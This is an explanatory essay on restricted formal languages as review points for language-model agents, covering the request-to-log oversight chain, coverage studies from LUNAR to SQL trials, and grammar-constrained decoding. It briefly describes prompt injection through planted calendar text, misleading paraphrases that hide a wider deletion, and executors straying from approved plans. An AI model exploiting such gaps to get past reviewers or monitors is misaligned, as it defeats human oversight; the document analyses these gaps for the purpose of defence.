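# Restricted languages as oversight points for language model agents

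## What is an intermediate representation, and where does oversight attach to it?

A language model agent uses software to take actions such as sending mail, changing a calendar or paying a bill. To do this, the model has to translate a person's request from ordinary language into something a computer can execute. An intermediate representation is a formal program that comes between the request and its execution, and that a person or a checker can inspect before it runs.

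The program can be general code, written in Python, a shell or another language that can express any computation. It can also be in a restricted language (programmers usually say "domain-specific language"), a small formal language that offers only the operations of one domain. SQL, for querying databases, is the best-known example. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an essay on software design, gives two more, the Mermaid notation for diagrams and the files that describe Kubernetes infrastructure. Such languages are of interest for safety because a reviewer has far less to look out for if an agent can ask for only a dozen operations than in a page of Python. Whether this advantage holds up with real requests and real reviewers needs to be tested.

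### Agents, tools and effects

Agents act through tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that gives access to a program running outside the model. The model writes the function's name and arguments, and other software executes the call. Some tools read the environment, some change it and some only compute, though a single SQL statement can do all three. Oversight mostly concerns effects, which are anything a program does outside itself, such as sending a message, deleting a file or making a payment. Reading can have effects too, since a web search sends the query to someone else's server.

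Most agents work in a loop, which *AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on defending agents against attack, describes step by step. The model receives its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. It may reason in text before writing a tool call. Software executes the call, the output goes into the model's context, and the model writes the next call. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted open standard for connecting agents to outside systems, a call is a short structured record. For example, the protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), shows a call to a tool named `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.

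A code action replaces the single call with a program that calls tools. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models write these programs in Python, so that one action could loop over many inputs and pass one tool's output to another. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes the same approach for agents with many tools, and warns that generated code needs a sandbox (an isolated place to run), resource limits and monitoring.

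Translation into restricted languages is much older than language model agents. It belongs to semantic parsing, a research field that goes back to the 1970s, and a semantic parser is a system that translates natural language into a formal representation of its meaning. One of the opening examples in Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, could come from an agent's inbox today: "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow." Liang's way of splitting up the problem is worth having. A request x arrives in a context c, here the user's calendar. The semantic parser maps x to a program z. An interpreter, the component that carries programs out, then runs z in the context and produces the action y:

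y = run(z, c)

Understanding the request and carrying it out are separate steps, and either can cause a wrong action. The program z may be wrong, or it may be right but run on a calendar that has since changed. Liang also observes that the choice of formal language determines which actions the system supports. Liang is discussing applications, but this is also the reason to use the language as a control.

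### One request in three forms

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Cancel my meetings with Priya next week and email Priya the reason." Even this ordinary request leaves details open. "Meetings with Priya" may mean one-to-one meetings or every meeting Priya attends. The request also doesn't give the reason, so the agent has to ask for it or make one up. In this example, today is Thursday 3 December 2026, the agent has asked, and the user has replied "I'm travelling". Next week's calendar has two one-to-one meetings with Priya and a project review with nine people, including Priya.

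As a series of tool calls, the job might go like this:

```
list_events   {"attendee": "priya@example.com", "from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-11"}
              (returns ev_41, ev_57, ev_63)
delete_event  {"id": "ev_41", "notify": "none"}
delete_event  {"id": "ev_57", "notify": "none"}
send_email    {"to": "priya@example.com",
               "body": "I am travelling next week, so I have cancelled our meetings."}
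```

The model writes each call after seeing the result of the previous one. It has left `ev_63` (the project review) alone, which means it has settled on the one-to-one reading, but that choice doesn't appear in any line. Anyone approving the first deletion sees an identifier and cannot know which calls will follow.

As a short Python program:

```python
for event in calendar.list_events("2026-12-07", "2026-12-11"):
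    if set(event.attendees) == {ME, PRIYA}:
        calendar.delete_event(event.id, notify="none")
mail.send(PRIYA, "I am travelling next week, so I have cancelled our meetings.")
```

The choice is now visible in the second line to a reader who knows that `==` between two sets means "exactly these people". The whole program is also written before any of it runs. But Python would also allow a fifth line that uploads the address book to a stranger's server.

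For the third form we need a language. This one covers a little calendar work and a little mail, and a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
program :=  one or more lines
line    :=  NAME = meetings WHO from DATE to DATE
         |  cancel NAME NOTICE
         |  email PERSON TEXT
WHO     :=  only_with PERSON  |  attended_by PERSON
NOTICE  :=  notify_all  |  notify_none
PERSON  :=  an entry in the user's address book
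DATE    :=  year-month-day
TEXT    :=  words in quotation marks
NAME    :=  a label for a set of meetings
```

The request becomes:

```
m = meetings only_with Priya from 2026-12-07 to 2026-12-11
cancel m notify_none
email Priya "I am travelling next week, so I have cancelled our meetings."
```

The two readings of "meetings with Priya" now differ by one word, `only_with` or `attended_by`. No line can open a file or contact a server of the model's choosing. An operation that ran arbitrary code or reached an arbitrary service would be an escape hatch and would undo much of the restriction. The language is also limited in what it can express. For example, it cannot move a meeting or exempt one out of five.

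The Python script and the three-line program are intermediate representations because someone can read either of them in full before it runs. The series of tool calls is not one, since it never exists as a whole in advance. Restricted languages in the research literature are richer than the one used in the three-line program but similar in kind. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes a calendar assistant built at Microsoft that translated "When is the next retreat?" into a search for an event named "retreat" that starts after the current time. The assistant ran the program at once and described the result afterwards, with no pause for review, so a formal program does not by itself amount to oversight.

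### The chain from request to log

An oversight point is a place in the chain from request to action where a person or a checker can stop the action. The full chain has seven steps: request, translation, automatic check, display to a person, decision, execution and log. Few systems have all seven, and each step can fail in its own way.

The request can be ambiguous or incomplete, as the Priya request is. An attacker can also add instructions through prompt injection, by planting them in material that the agent will read, such as the description of a calendar invitation. An agent that works call by call passes that description to the model between calls. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) prevents this by having the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, in a language with six kinds of step, and by never showing the model what the tools return.

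Translation can produce a program that is well formed but wrong. The translator, now usually the language model itself, may wrongly write `attended_by` or take "next week" to mean the next seven days. No grammar can guarantee a faithful translation, which is a program that does what the person meant. In the Microsoft assistant, the model had learned from annotated examples to read "next" as "after now".

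An automatic check comes next. SPA first tests whether the plan is well formed, then whether private or untrustworthy data would flow somewhere the rules forbid, and it abandons the request if either test fails. For the Priya program, a checker could confirm that Priya is in the address book and that `m` is defined before `cancel` uses it. It would also pass the `attended_by` version, because both are legitimate programs. Checkers can also have bugs or gaps in their rules.

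A reviewer may then see either the program or a gloss, a natural-language paraphrase shown in its place, which can be false. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025), which proposes a restricted workflow format for email agents, gives an example in which a user asks for `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` to be deleted. The description attached to the generated step names exactly those files, but the argument passed to the deletion tool is `*.txt`, which deletes every text file in reach. A reviewer who reads only the description will miss the error. Labels on tools can also be false. The Model Context Protocol allows a tool's supplier to mark it as read-only or destructive, but a post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stresses that they are only hints, which applications must not trust unless they trust the supplier.

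The characteristic failure at the decision is false approval, in which the reviewer accepts a program that is wrong or harmful. There may also be no reviewer. The Model Context Protocol specification says that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, but this is only a recommendation, since the document uses "must" for its binding rules. SPA's pipeline goes from the automatic check straight to execution.

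Whether the agent carries out the plan that someone approved depends on what executes it. SPA uses a deterministic interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, which by default treats the verified plan as guidance and may depart from it, while a separate monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule. It also offers a strict mode that holds the model to the plan. The difference matters a great deal for human review, because a reviewer who approves a plan that the executor may depart from is approving a likely course of events, not the actions themselves.

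Even an interpreter that runs a program exactly as written depends on the services it calls. The line `cancel m notify_none` specifies that no one is notified, but the calendar service has to suppress the notices. Google's *Events* reference states that, with an older notification setting for deleting a calendar entry, some emails may be sent even when the setting is off. A published agent recipe, skills.sh's *Cancel Meeting and Notify Attendees* (2026), deletes the event with notices to all attendees and then sends them a second message in a separate step. The program's effect can also change after approval. The label `m` stands for a description of some meetings, not a fixed list, so if Priya books a third one-to-one between approval and execution, the program will cancel that one as well.

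The last place oversight can attach is the log. A useful log ties each effect to the line of the program that caused it and to the person who approved it. A log that held only the program would miss any email the calendar service sent automatically. Reading logs is audit, and Meijer objects to relying on it because the damage may already be done when somebody notices. Nobody can unsend the email to Priya, for example. But an auditor knows which meetings disappeared, whereas a reviewer, working before execution, has only a description of which ones would. A representation might therefore serve one of them well and the other badly, so an auditable representation is not necessarily reviewable.

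### What the agent will do and what it may do

The Priya program is written in an action language, which states what the agent will do. A policy is a machine-readable rule about which programs or effects are allowed, and a policy language is the notation for such rules. He and colleagues keep the two strictly separate. In one of their examples, from an airline's customer service, the model drafts a plan to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. A separate policy requires every cancellation to come after a check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. The plan lacks this check, so the verifier rejects it before any tool runs. A human reader could easily have missed the problem, because the plan reads sensibly and the omission is only apparent when the plan is compared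 with the policy.

A policy for the calendar might forbid cancelling any meeting with more than five attendees. That would catch the mistaken `attended_by`, since the project review has nine, but it would also block a user who wanted the review cancelled. Because a policy is written once for many requests, it cannot account for what a particular user meant in a particular request. An error in a policy also affects more requests than an error in a single program. In Soteria, a language model drafts formal rules from the airline's written ones, and people then check them clause by clause because every later plan will depend on them.

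The two kinds of language overlap because a restricted action language already rules out some actions that a policy would otherwise have to forbid. The calendar language, for example, needs no rule against deleting files because it cannot express deletion. The small file language in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a later talk by Meijer, does include a deletion operation, but a separate proof rule accepts only programs that never use it. Both designs make deletion impossible if the checker and the interpreter work. But a policy is easier than a grammar to relax for one user or task, which may be convenient or hazardous depending on who relaxes it.

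### Four claims that need separate evidence

Advocates of restricted languages often combine several claims. Meijer, for instance, argues in a 2025 article that generated workflows make an agent's behaviour "interpretable, auditable, and explainable". It helps to separate four claims: the translation is faithful, the language covers the request, the program's effects are bounded, and people can judge the program.

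Testing the first means comparing programs with what people wanted. The `attended_by` program shows why no other test is enough. It uses only permitted operations and has bounded effects, but it cancels a meeting that eight other people were counting on.

Coverage is the share of real requests that a language can express, and measuring it requires requests that the language's designers did not write. Suppose the user asks to move Tuesday's meeting with Priya to Thursday, but the calendar language has no operation for moving meetings. The system can report that the language cannot express the request, or it can produce the closest available program, which cancels the meeting and sends an apology. In the second case, the gap in coverage causes an unfaithful translation, and the reviewer sees only a well-formed program that doesn't reveal the mismatch.

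Showing that effects are bounded requires an argument about the grammar, the policy, the interpreter and the services behind it, preferably with tests. When He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models, they found no violation of their specifications. This is good evidence about behavior under written rules, but it doesn't show whether a person would have spotted a bad plan by reading it. The guarantee of bounded effects would fail if the interpreter secretly deleted files while handling a read, an example given by AI Engineer.

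Testing whether people can judge programs requires giving reviewers right and wrong programs and counting the errors they catch. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* asserts that a reviewer can read a program in its example language as the description of an experiment, without auditing it line by line. This is a practitioner's observation about their own language, not a test of reviewers. Meijer has since dropped the claim altogether. In the 2026 talk, Meijer argues that designers should stop making such languages for humans, because machines write the programs, consume them and prove them safe. An agent built that way might well be incapable of a forbidden effect, but no one would be reading the line where `attended_by` was used instead of `only_with`.

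## How much of what people ask for can a restricted language express?

A grammar defines everything a language can express, but not how often people will want something else. Researchers have been building restricted languages for English requests since the late 1960s, but they have seldom collected requests from people doing real work and counted how many the language could express. One field trial did this at a university in the early 1980s. SQL could fully answer 84% of the tasks, and an English-language interface that translated into SQL could fully answer 74%. Many later figures are higher, but they come from requests that researchers had already limited to what the language could express.

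### From moon rocks to calendars

LUNAR, the best known of the early systems, answered questions about the chemistry of the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back. Its purpose, as Woods (1978) explained in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, was to let a geologist ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing the codes under which the database stored either. LUNAR translated each question into a program in a small formal language and ran it. This one prints the name of every sample that contains silicon:

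```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The slash introduces the set to search, the colon introduces a condition, and the semicolon introduces what to do with each sample that meets it. Conditions can contain other conditions, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The language could also count, average, find a maximum and express "the third" or "more than three". Its notation allowed for "most" and "many", but Woods's group did not implement them.

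In a demonstration in 1971, a preliminary version of LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as errors in the dictionary, and 10% failed because of real problems in parsing or interpretation. The questioners had received no instructions about phrasing, but the organizers admitted only questions about the contents of the database and excluded comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The 78% therefore measures how well LUNAR handled questions within its scope, but not how many of the questions geologists might want to ask fell within that scope. Woods acknowledges that the system was never fully tested in operational use.

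Most of the datasets that semantic parsing later relied on also leave out requests that their query languages cannot express. GeoQuery, which Zelle and Mooney introduced in 1996, grew to 880 questions about the geography of the United States, each with a matching query in a language based on Prolog. The language can combine relations such as "borders" and "population" with counts and superlatives, so a query can find the longest river in the states that border Texas. A question about how a state's population has changed since 1950 could not have entered the dataset, because the language has no way to express it. Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021) warn in their survey of the field, *Toward Code Generation*, that parsers of this kind are specific to one domain and may not generalize to questions outside it.

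Overnight, a 2015 Stanford project, worked in the opposite direction, from programs to requests. Its grammar generated programs in eight small domains, including a calendar, and paired each program with a stilted English sentence. Crowd workers then rewrote the sentences in natural English. This is a cheap way to get training data for a new language, but the language covers 100% of the resulting requests by construction, because each request was derived from a program.

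If-this-then-that recipes are better evidence of real needs, because users of the web service IFTTT wrote them for their own purposes. Each recipe in the research dataset joins one trigger to one action, such as saving every new photo from one site to a folder on another. Users could not write a recipe whose action depended on a second lookup, so the dataset leaves out requests of that kind. ThingTalk, a language from Stanford for virtual assistants, can express some of them. A ThingTalk program can wait for an event, look something up, filter the results and act on each of them, passing values from one step to the next. In early versions, every program followed this pattern, with no general loops.

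SMCalFlow, the dataset and language behind the Microsoft calendar assistant that Andreas and colleagues described, is unusual in having explicit markers for unsupported requests. Markers such as `FenceRecurring` and `FenceReminder` stand for requests the assistant recognizes but cannot carry out. Logging them would give a running measure of coverage, and any designer of an agent's language could easily add similar markers.

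### A trial with other people's requests

*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) tested SQL and NLS, an English-language interface with some 800 grammar rules, on requests that no language designer had written. New York University's business school kept records of more than 20,000 graduates and their donations. Over about half a year, staff with questions about these records passed 39 requests to eight paid advisers, mostly young people with a little computing experience. Each adviser used one of the two languages and switched to the other halfway through. The requests ranged from simple ones, such as the names of Californian alumni whose surname began with S, to complex ones that could take about 20 queries. The advisers made 87 attempts at these requests, each counted as one task.

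| | English interface (NLS) | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the language and data could fully answer | 73.8% | 84.4% |
| Tasks solved essentially correctly | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| The same, among fully answerable tasks only | 23.6% | 52.4% |
| Tasks that failed mainly for lack of a function | 24.4% | 2.3% |

The first row is the closest measure of coverage, though it also counts tasks that failed because the database did not hold the information. The percentages correspond to only 11 unanswerable tasks out of 42 for NLS and 7 out of 45 for SQL, so a few different requests could have closed the gap or doubled it. The last row is more informative. NLS could not sort its output or rearrange the columns, so it could not, for example, list donors in order of donation size. Jarke and colleagues think this limitation contributed heavily to the failures.

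The low success rates in the second and third rows were due in good part to 1980s equipment. The advisers worked over noisy telephone lines, and NLS was a prototype with serious bugs. After repairs, its success rate rose from 4.8% in the first half of the trial to 30% in the second. A current language model would presumably translate most of these requests easily, but it would not improve the first row, because better translation would not add the functions NLS lacked.

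Results with the same interface also varied widely by setting. *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System* (Jarke, Krause and Vassiliou, 1984) brings together trials in German and English, with about 100 people and more than 12,000 queries. At a school in Mannheim, where teachers used the interface to study pupils' grades, the error rate was 7%. When the developers moved that version to an IBM service department, the rate was 53%, too high for the user to tolerate. These rates include failed exchanges of every kind, so they are weak evidence about coverage alone. A single teacher also asked 6,603 of the 7,278 questions at the school and had over a year to learn what worked. Still, a designer who measures coverage with one group of users has little reason to expect the same figure with another.

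### Limits that users cannot see

All eight advisers in the alumni trial preferred SQL, even though its queries took about three times as many words and symbols as NLS queries. They found it predictable. With NLS, a slight rewording of a successful query could fail, with no indication of which part had caused the failure. The advisers reported that they could not figure out how to do the task in 52% of the NLS sessions, compared with 20% of the SQL sessions. When a query failed, SQL users tended to correct it, whereas NLS users discarded theirs and tried other words.

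In 1968 the linguist W. C. Watt called a restricted language habitable if people can express themselves in it without constantly going outside it. This is hard to achieve with English, because a system that understands some English appears to understand all of it. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1994) gives the example of a system called MASQUE, which could answer a question about the capitals of the countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but failed on "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Anyone who saw the first question answered would expect the second to work. Users may just as naturally make the opposite mistake and, after one question fails, give up on others that the system could have answered.

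Formal languages and on-screen forms largely avoid the problem, because a manual documents the language's syntax, a form displays its options, and any query that fits will get an answer. But the user has to learn the language or put up with the form.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues separate two reasons why a question may fail. It may be outside the system's linguistic coverage, meaning the system can handle the subject but not the wording, or outside its conceptual coverage, meaning the system has no such concept. Users usually cannot tell which has happened, so they will keep rephrasing a question about salaries for a system that has no concept of salaries, or abandon a question that needed only a different word order.

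In the Mannheim trial, the first kind of failure was surprisingly persistent. When the system did not know a word, teachers soon found a synonym. But it accepted the German for "students who are not promoted in class 5" only with the verb at the very end, and the main user kept putting it earlier, since people rarely choose word order consciously. Jarke and colleagues report that users often could not develop an effective strategy against such errors or learn to avoid the constructions that caused them.

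### What a language model can repair

Language models have largely solved the wording problem. A user who says "get Priya out of my diary next week" wants the program from the last section, and a current model will write it. The model needs only a description of the formal language and perhaps a few examples, not a grammar of English.

A Microsoft system for PowerPoint shows how much those examples matter. In *Natural Language Commanding via Program Synthesis*, Gandhi, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model from the GPT-3.5 family write programs in the Office Domain Specific Language, a new language that could not have been in its training data. With a description of the syntax but no example programs, the model passed about 10% of 197 tests. With five relevant examples, it passed 96%. The grading was generous, since programs could pass even if they added unrequested formatting to an acceptable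 result. Some requests were as vague as "make the slide look beautiful", which no interface of the 1980s could have acted on.

Now suppose the user says, "If Priya hasn't sent me the budget by noon on Friday, cancel our meetings next week." The calendar language has no condition, no way to wait and no way to look in the mailbox. No rewording will help. As with the request to move a meeting, a model may write the nearest available program instead of reporting the gap:

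```
m = meetings only_with Priya from 2026-12-07 to 2026-12-11
cancel m notify_none
```

This cancels the meetings at once, whether or not the budget arrives. An interface of LUNAR's generation would probably have rejected the sentence, which is irritating but harmless. The better a model is at finding some program for any sentence, the more it needs an explicit way to decline, such as SMCalFlow's markers. There is also a new form of the habitability problem. Users used to learn from rejections that the system had limits, and a model that handles any phrasing removes most of those clues, even though the language still lacks the same operations.

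Whether a language lacks only a word or a whole operation depends on what it can build by combining the operations it has. PowerPoint's language lacks only the word for a circle. When the model wrote a shape called "Circle" anyway, a correction step replaced it with an ellipse of equal height and width. The language also has no operation for charts. A model could perhaps draw the bars as rectangles, but they would not be connected to any data, which the user would discover when trying to update them.

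Some designers keep coverage narrow and refuse everything else. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on systems whose answers people will treat as fact, traces this approach to Popescu and colleagues, who in 2003 defined a class of questions that a system could answer with a guarantee of correctness. The paper's own system, GROUNDER, answers from a fixed pool of query templates and does not use the language model for any step that the answer's correctness depends on. This suits a service that only reports figures, because someone who gets no answer can look the number up elsewhere. It works less well for an agent, since the user still needs the refused job done.

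### How designers have widened coverage

The cheapest way to widen a language is to let its parts combine. The calendar language can describe meetings with Priya alone or all meetings that Priya attends, but not the group meetings only. One new rule is enough:

```
MEETINGS :=  meetings WHO from DATE to DATE
          |  ( MEETINGS ) except ( MEETINGS )
```

The group meetings are those that Priya attends, except those with Priya alone. The same rule lets the user cancel four meetings out of five, as long as a date is enough to identify the fifth. Programs in the language can still only cancel meetings and send emails, so there is no new kind of damage to check for. But a human reader must now subtract one set of meetings from another to know what the program will cancel.

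After developing a system for airline schedules, Woods tried the same method on the grammar that the system used to parse English, which was never meant to be a database for questions. The grammar stored individual links between states but no paths, which are sequences of links. Users could still ask how many paths without loops connected two states, because the language could define a path in terms of links. A well-chosen definition can thus let a language express a whole family of requests without any change to the data.

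Types can also let a language express more requests. In the calendar language, the recipient of an email has to be an entry in the address book. If that slot accepted any expression whose value is a person, "the organizer of Tuesday's review" would also fit. SMCalFlow works this way, describing events, people and times by typed constraints, such as "an event that starts after now", which it can combine and pass to a search. The types still prevent a date from filling a slot meant for a person. But the program may then contain a description instead of a name, so a reviewer who approves an email to "the organizer" has to know or look up who that is.

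People also refer back to what they said before. Database interfaces of the 1980s could handle follow-ups as short as "two smallest?" by filling in the rest from the previous question. SMCalFlow has two operators for this. `refer` finds something from earlier in the conversation that fits a description, and `revise` takes an earlier program, replaces one part and runs the result. If the user says "actually, make that the week after", the assistant needs to state only the new dates. The operators are less necessary with current models, which can read the conversation and write a complete new program that is also easier to review on its own. Neither method undoes actions already taken. If the assistant has already cancelled the first week's meetings, revising the dates cancels a second week's as well, unless something restores the first week's.

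The Office language is the most instructive of these, because its designers chose what to leave out for safety as well as convenience. Slides, shapes, pieces of text and other objects all have the same four kinds of statement: select, insert, format and delete. Users can reverse every operation with "undo", and no statement closes a file. The language also has no loops or if/else statements. Selection can replace a loop, since one statement can select every title in a presentation and a second can turn them all blue. For abilities that the language lacks, the designers added statements that call a specialized service. For example, `insert_images` passes a written description to an image generator. It can reach only that service, so it isn't an escape hatch, but a reviewer who approves the statement sees a description of the picture and not the picture itself.

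Gandhi and colleagues say that the four kinds of statement can represent the majority of what users ask for. They give no figure, and their tests could not provide one because, as they acknowledge, they wrote the 197 requests to fit the language and left out charts, file sharing and comments. The 96% therefore measures how well requests are translated when the language can express them, as LUNAR's 78% did 52 years earlier.

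A model can sometimes work around a missing condition by evaluating it in advance. Suppose the user wants smaller pictures on every slide that has more than one. The Office language has no "if", but a model that has seen the presentation can work out that the request concerns slides 3, 7 and 12 and name them one by one. This lets the language cover more requests without changing its grammar, but the program no longer shows why those slides were chosen. If the model wrongly left out slide 9, a reviewer would have to open the slides to find the mistake. In designs such as SPA, which hide tool results from the model, the model can't evaluate conditions on those results in advance, so the language must be able to express them. Evaluating in advance can't handle the request about Priya's budget in either kind of design, because the model would have to know on Thursday what will have arrived by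 Friday.

A tiny vocabulary can also give very high coverage. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of tools that agents in web browsers often act through a domain language with operations such as `click` and `type`. A handful of these will cover nearly everything a person can do on a website, including buying things and deleting accounts. Even with so few operations, the code is hard to review, because a reader can tell almost nothing about the effect from a line that clicks on a button. The effect depends on what the website attaches to the button. The calendar language covers far less, but a reader can tell from the word `cancel` what will happen. Coverage figures for two languages are therefore hard to compare unless their operations are at a similar level.

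### Ten steps in a row

Agents increasingly take on long tasks, where a small gap in coverage can matter a great deal. If a task has n steps and the language can express each step with probability p, independently of the others, it can express the whole task with probability pⁿ.

| Coverage of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
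| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

By this estimate, a language that handles nine steps out of ten would fail on about two thirds of ten-step tasks. To cover 90% of fifty-step tasks, a language would have to handle all but about one step in 500.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that steps are independent, which is probably wrong because gaps tend to cluster by subject. A system that doesn't cover salaries fails on every step that involves them but may handle every other step. Suppose a language can express every step of 80% of tasks and half the steps of the remaining 20%. It still covers 0.9 of single steps, but it can express 80% of ten-step tasks, rather than the 35% calculated by assuming independence. Assuming independence can also overestimate coverage. If every ten-step task contained exactly one unsupported step, coverage of steps would again be 0.9, but no task would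 be expressible. When coverage of steps is 0.99, coverage of ten-step tasks must be between 0.90 and 0.99, however the gaps are distributed. Below that level, a designer needs to measure coverage of whole tasks because it can't be inferred from single steps.

The formula also treats the steps in a task as fixed, although people can often complete the same task with different steps. In the alumni trial, only 14% of SQL users' queries produced essentially correct output, but the users still completed 44% of their tasks because they could try again. Trying again can make up for errors, but it makes up for a missing operation only if some other combination of operations does the same job.

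A language may, on the other hand, be able to express each step of a request but not the connection between them. For example, a user might ask to cancel the project review and email everyone who was going to attend. The calendar language can cancel the review and email a person, but it cannot pass the list of attendees from the first step to the second. Counting the steps it can express would still give full coverage. A model that knew the nine attendees' names could write nine separate emails, but one that did not know them could not complete the request. Jarke and colleagues graded tasks as well as queries for a similar reason. They observed that a high share of correct queries does not mean that anyone has completed the task.

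When a task contains an unsupported step, much depends on when the agent discovers it. Every task in the alumni trial was at least partly answerable, and a partial list of donors may still be useful, but a partly completed series of actions can be worse than none. An agent that works call by call might cancel a week of meetings before discovering that it has no operation for booking the replacements. If it has to write the complete program first, it discovers the missing operation before it changes the calendar, and the user can decide whether the part that the language can express is worth doing.

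## Does the translated program say what the person meant?

Even when a language can express a request, the translator still has to pick the right program from all those the language allows. Software can check almost instantly whether a program is well-formed, but it can't check whether the program does what the person meant, because the program doesn't record what the person had in mind. Language models now rarely write malformed programs, and they have become much better at writing programs that match the request, with recent models scoring above 90% on several tests. But some of the best-known tests have many errors in their answer keys, and some requests have no single right answer.

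### How a grammar constrains a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a step before the choice. A parser reads the program so far and works out which tokens could come next in some valid program. The software then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking, and scales up the rest until they add up to one again. If p(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, the new probability is

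p′(t) = p(t) / L

where L is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens. If the software does this at every step until the program is complete, the result is certain to be well-formed.

Take the request to cancel the user's meetings with Priya, and suppose for simplicity that each word of the calendar language is one token. After `m = meetings`, the grammar permits only `only_with` and `attended_by`. With invented probabilities, the step might look like this:

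| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `only_with` | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| `attended_by` | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| `with` | 0.15 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

Masking has removed `with`, which isn't a word in the language, but it doesn't help choose between the other two, since both lead to valid programs. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, masking raises the chance of writing `attended_by`, which also cancels the nine-person project review, from 30% to 37.5%. Some attempts that would have ended in a visible syntax error now produce a valid program that cancels the wrong meetings.

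The effect is worse when the language has no suitable operation. Suppose the user asks to move a meeting, and at the start of a new line the model gives 0.95 to `move`, 0.04 to `cancel` and 0.01 to `email`. The calendar language has no `move`, so masking raises the probability of `cancel` to 0.8. L is only 0.05 here, a clear sign that the model was about to write something else, but ordinary constrained decoding doesn't use it.

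### What constraints add to accuracy

Early large models were trained on a great deal of English but very little of any specialized formal language. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore had GPT-3 translate requests into a stilted English that a grammar could convert mechanically into programs. For example, "which january 2nd meetings is alice attenting [sic]" corresponds to "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice". On calendar questions from the Overnight dataset, GPT-3 got 50% right when it wrote programs directly without a mask. Either the stilted English or the mask alone raised this to 68%, and the two together raised it to 82%. The masked runs also kept ten candidate translations during decoding while the unmasked runs kept only one, so the extra candidates may account for some of the gain attributed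 to the mask.

Grammar prompting makes the model choose its operations before it writes the program. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's Codex first listed the few grammar rules it predicted it would need, then wrote a program using only those. With 16 examples in the prompt, Codex reproduced the reference program for 46.4% of SMCalFlow requests with ordinary prompting, 49.2% when a mask was added, and 52.4% with grammar prompting and a mask. When the researchers supplied exactly the rules used in the reference program, the figure rose to 83.6%. Those rules reveal much of the answer, but the increase suggests that the main difficulty was choosing the operations rather than arranging them.

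One of their examples shows what the model still decides. The request is "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM", and the model's draft names the attendee as `Jean's Manager`, which the grammar doesn't permit. The parser finds two ways to continue from the last valid point, `Jean` and `FindManager(`. Both lead to valid programs, but the first invites Jean and the second invites Jean's manager. The software uses the model's probabilities to choose, and here they favor the manager.

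Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use the discarded value L in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their software develops ten partial programs side by side. It extends each one through the mask and multiplies its weight by L, so a program loses weight whenever the mask forces it onto a path to which the model gave low probability. The software can also run checks that would be too slow for every possible token, such as whether a column belongs to the tables in the query. It then copies the partial programs with high weights and drops those with low ones.

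With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, masking alone raised accuracy on SQL from 53.1% to 55.9%, weighting by L raised it to 59.7%, and the full method raised it to 62.0%. On planning goals, the full method raised accuracy from 6.3% to 41.9%, but the extra check there ran a plan already known to be correct to test whether it achieved the goal, and a user who needs a plan would not have one to supply.

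The errors that a mask prevents have since become rare. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports one syntax error in 540 answers from six 2025 models that were given only a prompt. There is now a good case for dropping the mask and letting a parser reject invalid programs afterwards. The parser gives the same protection, and when it rejects `move`, the user learns that the language can't move meetings.

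### Translating questions into SQL

Translation into SQL has the longest record of measured accuracy. In the usual test, software runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and counts the model's query as correct if the results match. The Spider benchmark appeared in 2018, followed by BIRD, which has more than 12,500 questions on 95 databases. Spider 2.0 then added business databases that often have over 1,000 columns, with questions that often require queries of over 100 lines.

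The paper that introduced *Spider 2.0* reported that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. By the end of May 2026, the top entry on XLANG Lab's Spider 2.0 leaderboard had reached 90.3% on the version with 547 questions. On the same list, o1-preview with the lab's own basic agent has 23.6%. BIRD's leaderboard gives a human baseline of 92.96%, set by data engineers and database students. Google Cloud announced a BIRD record of 76.13% for a single trained model, in a category that restricts the multi-step frameworks most top systems rely on.

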